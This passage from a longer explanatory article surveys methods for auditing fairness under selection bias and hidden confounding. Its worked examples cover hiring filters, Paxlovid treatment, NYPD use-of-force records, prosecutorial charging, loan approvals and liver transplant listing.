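gap ≤ max_z P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Z = z, S = 1) − min_z P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Z = z, S = 1)

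A group's true approval rate is an average of its rates at the different values of Z, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them, however Z is distributed in the population. To check for equal error rates, the auditor makes the same comparison among people with the same outcome.

The same reasoning applies to outcome rates. In the example of the partial filter, which kept 80% of former interns and 40% of other applicants, the files show a job rate of 60% for former interns and 20% for other applicants in both groups. Each group's true rate therefore lies between 20% and 60%, and the gap lies between −40 and +40 points. If the auditor learns that 80% of group 0 had internships, that group's rate must be 52%, and the range shrinks to between −8 and +32 points. If the auditor also learns group 1's internship rate, standardisation gives the exact gap of 16 points.

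Zhu and colleagues mainly study another intermediate case, in which outside data cover only some of the variables in Z. For example, a census might show how each group is distributed across postcodes but not across incomes. The auditor then averages over postcodes and takes the worst case over incomes within each postcode. In a test with 100 models and filters that depended on three variables, the bounds came closer to the true disparity as the outside data covered more of those variables.

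They also prove that Z need not include the outcome, even when the outcome affects selection. The auditor can instead use features that separate the outcome from the rest of the model's inputs. This is useful because a census is more likely to record such features than whether someone would repay a loan.

However, the bound can be wrong because it uses only the values of Z that appear in the records. If the files contain nobody without an internship, the formula compares 60% with 60% and gives an upper bound of zero, although the true gap is 16 points. An auditor with such files has to use the wider range of −36 to +44.

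Zhu and colleagues also use the upper bound in training, by penalising a model when its bound is high. They tested this on the Adult data, law school records, 3.2 million mortgage applications and synthetic data. In each case they filtered the training records and left the test records complete. Without outside data, their strictest models kept the disparity in approvals among people with the same outcome below 0.05 on every dataset. Most of the standard fairness methods they compared did not remove the disparity, because those methods made the model fair only on the filtered records.

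This protection can reduce accuracy. A bound of zero requires the highest approval rate in one group to be no higher than the lowest rate in the other, so the model can make little use of anything related to Z. Going from a moderate fairness requirement to the strictest one lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by around 8% on the Adult data and by under 1% on the other datasets. In a separate test of demographic parity on Adult, partial outside data raised the score of a model with no disparity from 0.52 to 0.59.

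Only some filters call for such measures. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary models under five filters, using synthetic data in which group and outcome were unrelated. On complete test data, the disparity was at most 0.017 for four of the filters and reached 0.235 for the fifth. In the fifth filter, which is close to the base form, selection depended on both the outcome and a variable linked to group.

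### Hidden reasons behind a decision

Bounds can be informative even without a limit on how badly an assumption fails. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) studies how often each group receives a scarce treatment among people who would suffer harm without it. Nobody can observe this rate directly, because we can't see what would have happened to treated patients without the treatment. Doctors may also have acted on signs of need that the data don't record.

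Their solution uses records from before the treatment existed, which show how many similar patients died without it. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients would die if untreated, and that doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived anyway, so at least 40 of the 90 patients in need received treatment. The treatment rate among patients in need therefore lies between 40/90 (44%) and 50/90 (56%), however the doctors chose whom to treat.

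With less extreme numbers, the bounds can be useless. If 30 of 100 patients would die and doctors treat 30, the treatment rate among patients in need could be anything from 0% to 100%. Recorded features can narrow the bounds. Suppose 20 of the patients are old, of whom 18 would die and 16 get the treatment. Among the 80 younger patients, 12 would die and 14 get it. Doctors must then have treated 14 to 16 of the 18 old patients in need, and 0 to 12 of the 12 younger ones. In total, they treated between 14 and 28 of the 30 patients in need, a rate of 47% to 93%.

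If this is still too wide, the auditor can limit the hidden reasons with a parameter γ:

1/γ ≤ P(T = 1 | would survive untreated, X) / P(T = 1 | would die untreated, X) ≤ γ

Here T = 1 means the patient received treatment. With γ = 1, need makes no difference to treatment among patients with the same recorded features X. Larger values of γ allow need to have a stronger hidden influence on treatment.

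Byun and colleagues applied this to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, using US records of outpatients who had tested positive. Among patients who would die without treatment, Black patients received the drug less often than white patients for every γ up to 1.12, and less often than Asian patients up to 1.2. For comparison, the researchers computed the same kind of ratio for diabetes, a known risk factor, and got 1.09. A hidden factor would therefore have to affect treatment somewhat more than diabetes does to explain the gap between Black and white patients.

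This is better evidence than an unadjusted gap, but the margin between 1.09 and 1.12 is small, and the comparison doesn't account for hidden factors that matter more than diabetes. The method also assumes that the risk of death for patients with given features stayed the same after the drug arrived. A new variant of the virus could make this assumption false.

In this study, γ accounts for hidden confounding but not for selection bias from patients who never took a test and are therefore missing from the records. An auditor worried about both problems would need a second parameter for the missing patients, which would widen the bounds.

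### Doubt about the causal graph

Each of these methods assumes a causal graph, but they require different amounts of detail. The selection graph of Fawkes and colleagues lets the hidden variable affect almost everything, so it rules out few filters and gives wide bounds. The method of Zhu and colleagues requires knowing what affected selection. Measuring counterfactual fairness requires arrows from group membership to every feature it affects, and auditors are rarely sure of these.

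In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) quantify this uncertainty about the causal graph. They resample the data many times and run a causal discovery algorithm, which infers a graph's arrows from patterns of association, on each sample. They collect every graph that fits. For each graph, they change people's group, recompute the features that depend on group membership and count how many predictions change.

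In a test on synthetic data, the share of negative predictions that became positive for a logistic regression model depended on which arrows the researchers allowed:

| Restriction on the graphs | Average share that switched | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0–60% |
| Nothing affects group membership | 57.9% | 50–66.7% |
| Group membership does not affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0–6.7% |

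The last two rows have fairly narrow intervals but opposite conclusions. A narrow interval means that the result varies little among graphs that satisfy the restriction, but the restriction itself may be false. On the Adult data, an analysis without restrictions pointed to no discrimination, with high uncertainty. When the researchers required sex, race, age and native country to come before the other variables, the same procedure found unfairness to women with high confidence.

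This calculation does not account for selection bias. Valério and colleagues state that their discovery algorithm assumes there is none, so every graph in the collection shares that assumption. Resampling cannot reveal selection bias, because each new sample comes from the same filtered records. In the union example, politics and hiring are related among members even though the employer ignores politics. With enough records, nearly every resample would show that association, and the algorithm could assign high confidence to a false link.

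*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared four discovery algorithms on records of 299 heart-failure patients. The best one found 10 of the 27 links in a graph that the researchers drew with a medical expert. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with a graph from FCI, one of the four algorithms. The indirect effect also changed sign.

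These reversals are weak evidence that the choice of graph matters, because the estimates were so imprecise. With the expert's graph, both effects had standard deviations above 39 points. That graph also reflects one expert's views and contains loops, which most discovery methods rule out. The low number of recovered links is stronger evidence. The study does not examine how patients entered the dataset, so it gives no estimate of how much selection contributes to the disagreement.

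Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three causal discovery algorithms on the Adult data and got three different accounts of what affects income. One found both direct and indirect paths from sex to income, and another found a direct path from sex but none from race. The third, FCI, could determine the direction of every arrow only on a path from marital status, and left the roles of race and sex open. The researchers argue that "no path found under this specification" is a much weaker claim than "race does not affect income", and that auditors should be free to report a question as unresolved.

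They propose attaching a "Causal Card" to each fairness claim. The card records the graphs considered, the assumptions and omissions that matter, and whether the claim is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. An auditor could use the same labels for doubts about selection. In the internship example, the claim that group 1 is not ahead is unresolved without assumptions about the missing applicants. It holds under the two assumptions in the table, but it is sensitive to both.

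### Sampling error and tolerances

Statistical tests address sampling uncertainty, and a precise result can hide uncertainty about selection. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance the auditor set in advance, rather than whether it is exactly zero. Its stricter procedure certifies a violation only if the lower confidence limit for the disparity is above the tolerance. The paper also offers a "sensitivity screening" procedure, which is meant to catch more violations and is unrelated to sensitivity analysis.

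Tang and colleagues assume that the audit records are independent draws from the population of interest. If so, as the sample grows, the chance of certifying a violation approaches 100% when the disparity is above the tolerance and zero when it is below. With filtered records, the test compares the apparent disparity with the tolerance instead. In the base-form example, the true gap was zero and the apparent gap was 16.7 points, so with a tolerance of 5 points, a larger archive would make the auditor more likely to certify a violation that does not exist.

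The auditor can allow for both sampling error and selection bias by widening the confidence interval by the largest distortion that selection could plausibly cause. Suppose the measured gap is 12 points and its lower confidence limit is 9. If the sensitivity analysis shows that selection could have added up to 6 points, the lower limit falls to 3, and the auditor can no longer certify that the gap exceeds 5.

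## Records of real decisions: police stops, loans and transplant lists

Researchers have to estimate or argue about the strength of the filter in real records, because nobody sets it in advance. They have argued a great deal about police records.

### What stop records leave out

The New York Police Department's database for 2003 to 2013 covers about 5 million stops of pedestrians, most of whom were not white. It records any force that officers used, but it omits people whom officers saw and did not stop. In 2019 the economist Roland Fryer used these data to compare the use of force against Black, Hispanic and white people who had been stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this comparison understates racial bias if officers also discriminate when they choose whom to stop. This is the mediator form of selection bias, with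 the stop as M.

The argument depends on how officers would respond to different behavior. They would stop anyone they saw committing an assault, but they might stop a Black person for jaywalking and let a white person go. The records would then include white people only from serious encounters, but Black people from both serious and minor ones.

Suppose officers meet 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people in the same circumstances. In each group, 100 encounters are serious and another 100 are minor. Officers stop everyone in the serious encounters, but only Black people in the minor ones. After a stop, they use force in 40% of serious encounters and 10% of minor ones, regardless of race.

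Officers used force in 40 of 100 recorded stops of white people (40%) and 50 of 200 recorded stops of Black people (25%). The ten additional uses of force against Black people all happened in stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. An auditor who compared only the percentages might wrongly conclude that officers treat white people more harshly.

Knox and colleagues correct the gap with one extra number, ρ, the share of stops of Black people that officers would not have made if the person had been white:

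effect among stopped Black people = apparent gap + ρ × force rate among stopped white people

Here that is −15 + 0.5 × 40 = 5 points, which matches the ten extra uses of force in 200 stops.

The average effect over all 300 stops is harder to find because it also depends on how often officers would have used force against the stopped white people had they been Black. The records don't separate Black people's serious encounters from their minor ones. The rate of force in their serious encounters was 25% if force was equally common in both kinds, and 50% if all 50 uses of force happened in serious encounters. The average effect therefore lies between −1.7 and 6.7 points, and the true value in the example is 3.3.

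These calculations rest on four assumptions:

- Officers record every encounter in which they use force.
- They never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a Black or Hispanic person go.
- Force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in discriminatory stops.
- Among encounters with the same recorded circumstances, officers meet people of each group in comparable situations.

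Nobody can test the last assumption with data on stops alone. Knox and colleagues point out that earlier studies needed it too, and also assumed either that officers don't discriminate in stops or that they use force equally often in discriminatory and other stops.

### How many stops were discriminatory

The stop records are compatible with almost any value of ρ, so Knox and colleagues took its value from earlier research. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss compared New York stops in 1998–99 with the previous year's arrests in each racial group. Their results imply that differences in arrests could not explain 32% of stops of Black people and 35% of stops of Hispanic people. These figures are too low if past arrests also reflect discrimination, which they may.

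The other estimate uses the share of stops in which officers found evidence of the suspected crime. Goel, Rao and Shroff put this at 3.8% for white people and 2.5% for Black people in similar situations. Suppose officers find evidence on 3.8% of the Black people they would have stopped regardless of race, and never find any in discriminatory stops. Then 34% of stops of Black people must be discriminatory to bring the average down to 2.5%. If officers sometimes find evidence in discriminatory stops, more than 34% must be discriminatory.

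The table gives the estimated effect of race, in extra uses of force per 1,000 stops, with ρ = 0.35 for both groups. Every estimate adjusts for recorded circumstances such as precinct and the person's behaviour.

| Level of force, at least | Black people, uncorrected | Black people, corrected | Hispanic people, uncorrected | Hispanic people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using hands | 23.5 | 87.0 to 96.7 | 15.4 | 78.9 to 88.3 |
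| Pushing to a wall | 6.7 | 26.5 to 30.2 | 2.4 | 22.2 to 25.8 |
| Handcuffing | 4.0 | 16.6 to 19.1 | 0.4 | 13.1 to 15.3 |
| Pointing a weapon | 0.6 | 1.6 to 1.9 | −0.3 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

The published article has two corrections. An *Erratum* (2020) lowered a figure in the text for pushing Hispanic people to a wall from at least 26 extra cases to at least 22. In *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) report that a coding error set the value for Black people to 0.35 instead of the intended 0.32. Using 0.32 changes the lower bound for handcuffing Black people from 16.6 to 15.5, so the error makes little difference.

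Officers used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times in these records. The uncorrected estimate is that about 75,000 of these cases (10%) would not have happened had the person been white. The corrected estimate is about 307,000 (39%). The correction is proportional to ρ, the share of stops that were discriminatory, so if ρ were half as large, the estimate would be about 191,000 (roughly a quarter). The uncorrected estimate is probably far too low, but the corrected one is only as reliable as the estimates of ρ, one of which comes from stops made years before these.

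Knox and colleagues also found that Fryer's analysis of baton and pepper spray use had dropped every stop in which officers used only a lower level of force. This removed 21.5% of all stops and 99.8% of those with any force. Knox and colleagues kept these stops and counted them as cases without the higher level of force.

### Discrimination at a later stage

Gaebler and colleagues reply that researchers can still use filtered records to answer a narrower question, such as whether prosecutors discriminate among the people officers arrested. This approach depends on subset ignorability, which here means that prosecutors would have charged similar people from both groups equally often if every file had listed the same race.

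They tested this approach on felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the 14,686 Black people and 50% of the 11,232 white people. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offences, location and other details, the charging rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower than for similar white people, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The charging rate for men was 2.5 points higher than for similar women.

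The data lack some of what prosecutors see, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably doesn't hold exactly. In Gaebler and colleagues' simulations, only 1% to 30% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect when the analyst lacked the police report, compared with 94% to 96% when the analyst had it.

Gaebler and colleagues therefore calculated how much a missing factor could change the real estimates. A factor as informative as criminal history could not reverse the sign of the estimate for race, but one as informative as the alleged offences could. In the extreme case of a factor as informative as all the recorded details except the offences, the effect of race could exceed 13 points. They conclude that race had a limited effect on charging in this county. That seems reasonable if the files contain most of what prosecutors rely on, but this can't be confirmed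 from the data.

The process as a whole can still be unfair when the effect at this stage is small. In 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession, prosecutors charged Black and white people at almost the same rate. Yet 62% of those they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. Charging at nearly equal rates preserved whatever disparity already existed among the people arrested.

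### The assumption that divides the two sides

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) answered an early version of this argument in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. They call subset ignorability a "knife-edge" condition when the same officer decides whom to stop and whether to use force. An officer's suspicion or mood affects both decisions and rarely appears in the records. If officers also discriminate in stops, the people stopped from each group differ in ways the analyst can't see. Subset ignorability then holds only if separate errors happen to cancel exactly.

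The table below uses the earlier example to show how much this matters. Race still has no effect on force once an officer has stopped someone, and officers still use force in 40% of serious encounters. Only the force rate in minor encounters changes. Gaps and effects are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more force against Black people.

| Force rate in minor encounters | Recorded force rates, Black and white people | Apparent gap | Effect of race after the stop | Effect of race on stopped Black people, including the stop |
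|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% and 40% | −15 | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 40% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 60% | 50% and 40% | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Subset ignorability holds only in the middle row, where the apparent gap correctly shows no discrimination after the stop but does not capture the 20-point total effect, which includes the stop. The bottom row could arise if the most aggressive officers also make most of the discriminatory stops. The apparent gap then overstates discrimination after the stop but still understates the total effect.

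Knox and colleagues rule out the bottom row by assuming that force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a Black person. Their claim that the usual comparison understates discrimination after the stop depends on this assumption. Their correction for stopped Black people does not, because it uses only the overall force rate in each group and ρ.

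The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest, and mainly about whether something unrecorded affects both selection and the later decision. Both accept that stop records alone can't reveal the total effect of race across the two decisions. Knox and colleagues also list situations in which subset ignorability holds automatically, such as when no unrecorded factor affects both decisions. The prosecutor example can meet that condition, because an officer's suspicion influences the prosecutor only through the written report. In their published article, Gaebler and colleagues describe officers' use of force as a difficult case for their method.

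### Estimating the filter from differences between officers

Data on people whom officers didn't stop would answer part of the question. Knox and colleagues suggest recording passing cars with highway cameras and matching their number plates with police records. In the earlier example, an auditor who knew that officers had encountered 1,000 people from each group could calculate that they used force in 5% of encounters with Black people and 4% of those with white people. The effect of race is then 1 percentage point per encounter, and the auditor can calculate it without knowing ρ.

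*Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) uses differences among officers in Chicago and Seattle to estimate the missing information about people who were not arrested. Some officers make many more arrests per shift than colleagues on similar assignments. The people arrested by the most active officers should resemble everyone at risk of arrest, because those officers let the fewest people go.

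This requires that officers on the same assignment encounter the same kinds of people, and that some very active officer would make any arrest that a colleague would make. Together these assumptions limit how much the racial mix of arrests can differ between officers, and the data were consistent with those limits.

Black people made up 56% of those arrested but about 49% of those at risk of arrest. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of people who weren't Black, and the rate for Black people was 0.55 percentage points higher. After correction for selection bias, the gap was 1.1 points.

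These figures are enough to reproduce the correction. If officers make 1,000 arrests from a pool of Black people at risk of arrest, a force rate of 2.85% means they use force about 28 times. The two percentages imply that officers would make only about 755 arrests from an equally large pool of other people, and at a force rate of 2.3% they would use force about 17 times. The difference is about 11 uses of force per 1,000 arrests of Black people, or 1.1 percentage points.

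This is the same arithmetic Knox and colleagues use, with 0.245 in place of ρ. The New York figures of 0.32 to 0.35 concern stops in another city and period, so they need not match 0.245. Goncalves and colleagues estimate their figure from the same departments and arrests they study, which makes their correction easier to defend.

The corrected gap is a difference in rates, not necessarily an effect of race. Differences in gender, age and type of offence explain about 30% of it. Attributing the remaining 70% to race assumes that no other relevant factor is missing.

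The method also can't detect every kind of discrimination. If even the most active officers arrest Black people on weaker grounds, the method counts those people as part of the population at risk, and the correction is too small. Nor does it correct for discrimination in where the police patrol.

Goncalves and colleagues also applied their estimate of selection in Chicago and Seattle to other studies, assuming that selection was similar there. Fryer had found that, if anything, officers were less likely to shoot Black people. The correction shrinks that gap but doesn't reverse it. For pretrial detention, a rough calculation using another study's summary figures tripled the estimated racial disparity.

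### The same idea applied to loans

People made the decisions in all of these records, but a fairness audit usually examines a model. An auditor who can run the model doesn't need subset ignorability to test whether it uses the stated group. However, selective labels still limit what a lender can learn about the model's error rates.

Goncalves and colleagues suggest that their approach could work wherever staff have discretion over who enters a dataset. A lender that assigns applicants to loan officers at random could use a simple version.

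Suppose a typical loan officer handles 200 applicants from one group and approves 100, of whom 85 repay. A new model would approve 80 of those 85, so its approval rate among known repayers is 94%. It would also approve 20 of the 100 applicants the officer rejected, but nobody knows which of those 100 would have repaid. The model's approval rate among all applicants who would repay is lowest, at 80/165 = 48%, if the only rejected applicants who would have repaid are the 80 the model also rejects. It is highest, at 100/105 = 95%, if they are the 20 the model approves.

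Now suppose the most lenient officer approves 180 of 200 similar applicants, and 135 of them repay. The model would approve 90 of those 135, or 67%, and reject all 20 applicants the officer turned down. Its true approval rate among applicants who would repay is therefore between 90/155 = 58%, if all 20 would have repaid, and 67%, if none would have.

| Files used | Rate in the records | Possible true rate |
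|---|---|---|
| Typical officer | 94% | 48% to 95% |
| Most lenient officer | 67% | 58% to 67% |

The auditor can tell from the lenient officer's files, but not from the typical officer's, that the model rejects at least a third of good applicants. This calculation requires applicants to be assigned to officers at random, and it would be wrong if managers sent the strongest applicants to the most lenient officers. It doesn't require the lenient officer to approve everyone a colleague would approve. The auditor also has fewer files, so sampling error is larger.

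### Who completes a transplant evaluation

In the transplant data, patients can drop out before a committee decides whether to put them on the transplant list. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* uses records of patients referred to Johns Hopkins Hospital for a liver transplant in 2016 and 2017. Before the decision, each patient goes through medical tests and a psychosocial review, in which a social worker considers matters such as family support, housing and transport.

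Of 593 referred patients, 419 completed the evaluation. White patients made up 67% of those who completed it and 55% of those who didn't. Patients who dropped out also tended to come from slightly more deprived neighbourhoods.

The study examines how much socioeconomic position affects listing, and how much of that effect occurs through the psychosocial review. It uses private insurance as a stand-in for socioeconomic position. Among patients who completed the evaluation, the committee listed 123 of the 171 with private insurance (72%) and 124 of the other 248 (50%).

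The hospital knows the age, sex, race and neighbourhood of every referred patient, including those who dropped out. The study uses these background variables to correct for selection, which works under four conditions:

- None of the background variables is a consequence of anything on the path from insurance to listing.
- Among patients who completed the evaluation, the background variables block every non-causal path between insurance and listing.
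- Apart from the effects of insurance, the background variables account for any association between completing the evaluation and listing.
- Among patients who completed the evaluation, the background variables also block every non-causal path between the psychosocial review and listing.

The analysis then weights each patient by P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | z), where z denotes the background variables. The estimates use the 361 of 497 patients with complete data. They are risk ratios, so 1.39 means private insurance makes listing 39% more likely.

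| Effect of private insurance | Uncorrected (95% interval) | Corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Through the psychosocial review | 1.11 (1.04–1.19) | 1.10 (1.03–1.19) |
| Through all other paths | 1.26 (1.06–1.56) | 1.26 (1.05–1.49) |
| Total | 1.39 (1.20–1.63) | 1.39 (1.19–1.67) |

The correction hardly changes the results, possibly because insurance has a similar effect for patients of different ages, sexes, races and neighbourhoods. In the study's simulation, selection distorted the estimate of the direct effect, which varied with the variable that determined selection, but not the estimate of the indirect effect, because that effect was the same for everyone. Another possible reason is that the background variables only weakly predict who completes the evaluation.

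Neither explanation rules out bias from something the hospital didn't record. The study suggests that patients may drop out because of unstable housing or trouble getting to appointments, and social workers consider housing and transport in their review. If these problems affect both who completes the evaluation and how the review turns out, the third condition fails, and weights based on age, sex, race and neighbourhood can't fully correct for the resulting bias. The similar estimates are therefore evidence only against selection bias from the recorded variables.

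The correction also treats patients who dropped out as if they could have completed the evaluation and received a decision. But if nobody gets onto the list without an evaluation, dropping out is one way patients miss a transplant. The study reports race for everyone referred, but not insurance status, so the two ways of counting can be compared for white and Black patients.

| | White patients | Black patients | Ratio |
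|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the evaluation | 280 of 375 (75%) | 81 of 122 (66%) | 0.89 |
| On the list, among those who completed it | 179 of 280 (64%) | 36 of 81 (44%) | 0.70 |
| On the list, among all referred | 179 of 375 (48%) | 36 of 122 (30%) | 0.62 |

The disparity is larger as a ratio among all referred patients than among those who completed the evaluation, because Black patients were also less likely to complete it. In percentage points it is slightly smaller, at 18 instead of 19, because both listing rates are lower. These are raw rates and don't show what caused the gap. A hospital that audited a listing model only on completed evaluations would leave out 41 of the 122 referred Black patients and 95 of the 375 referred white patients.
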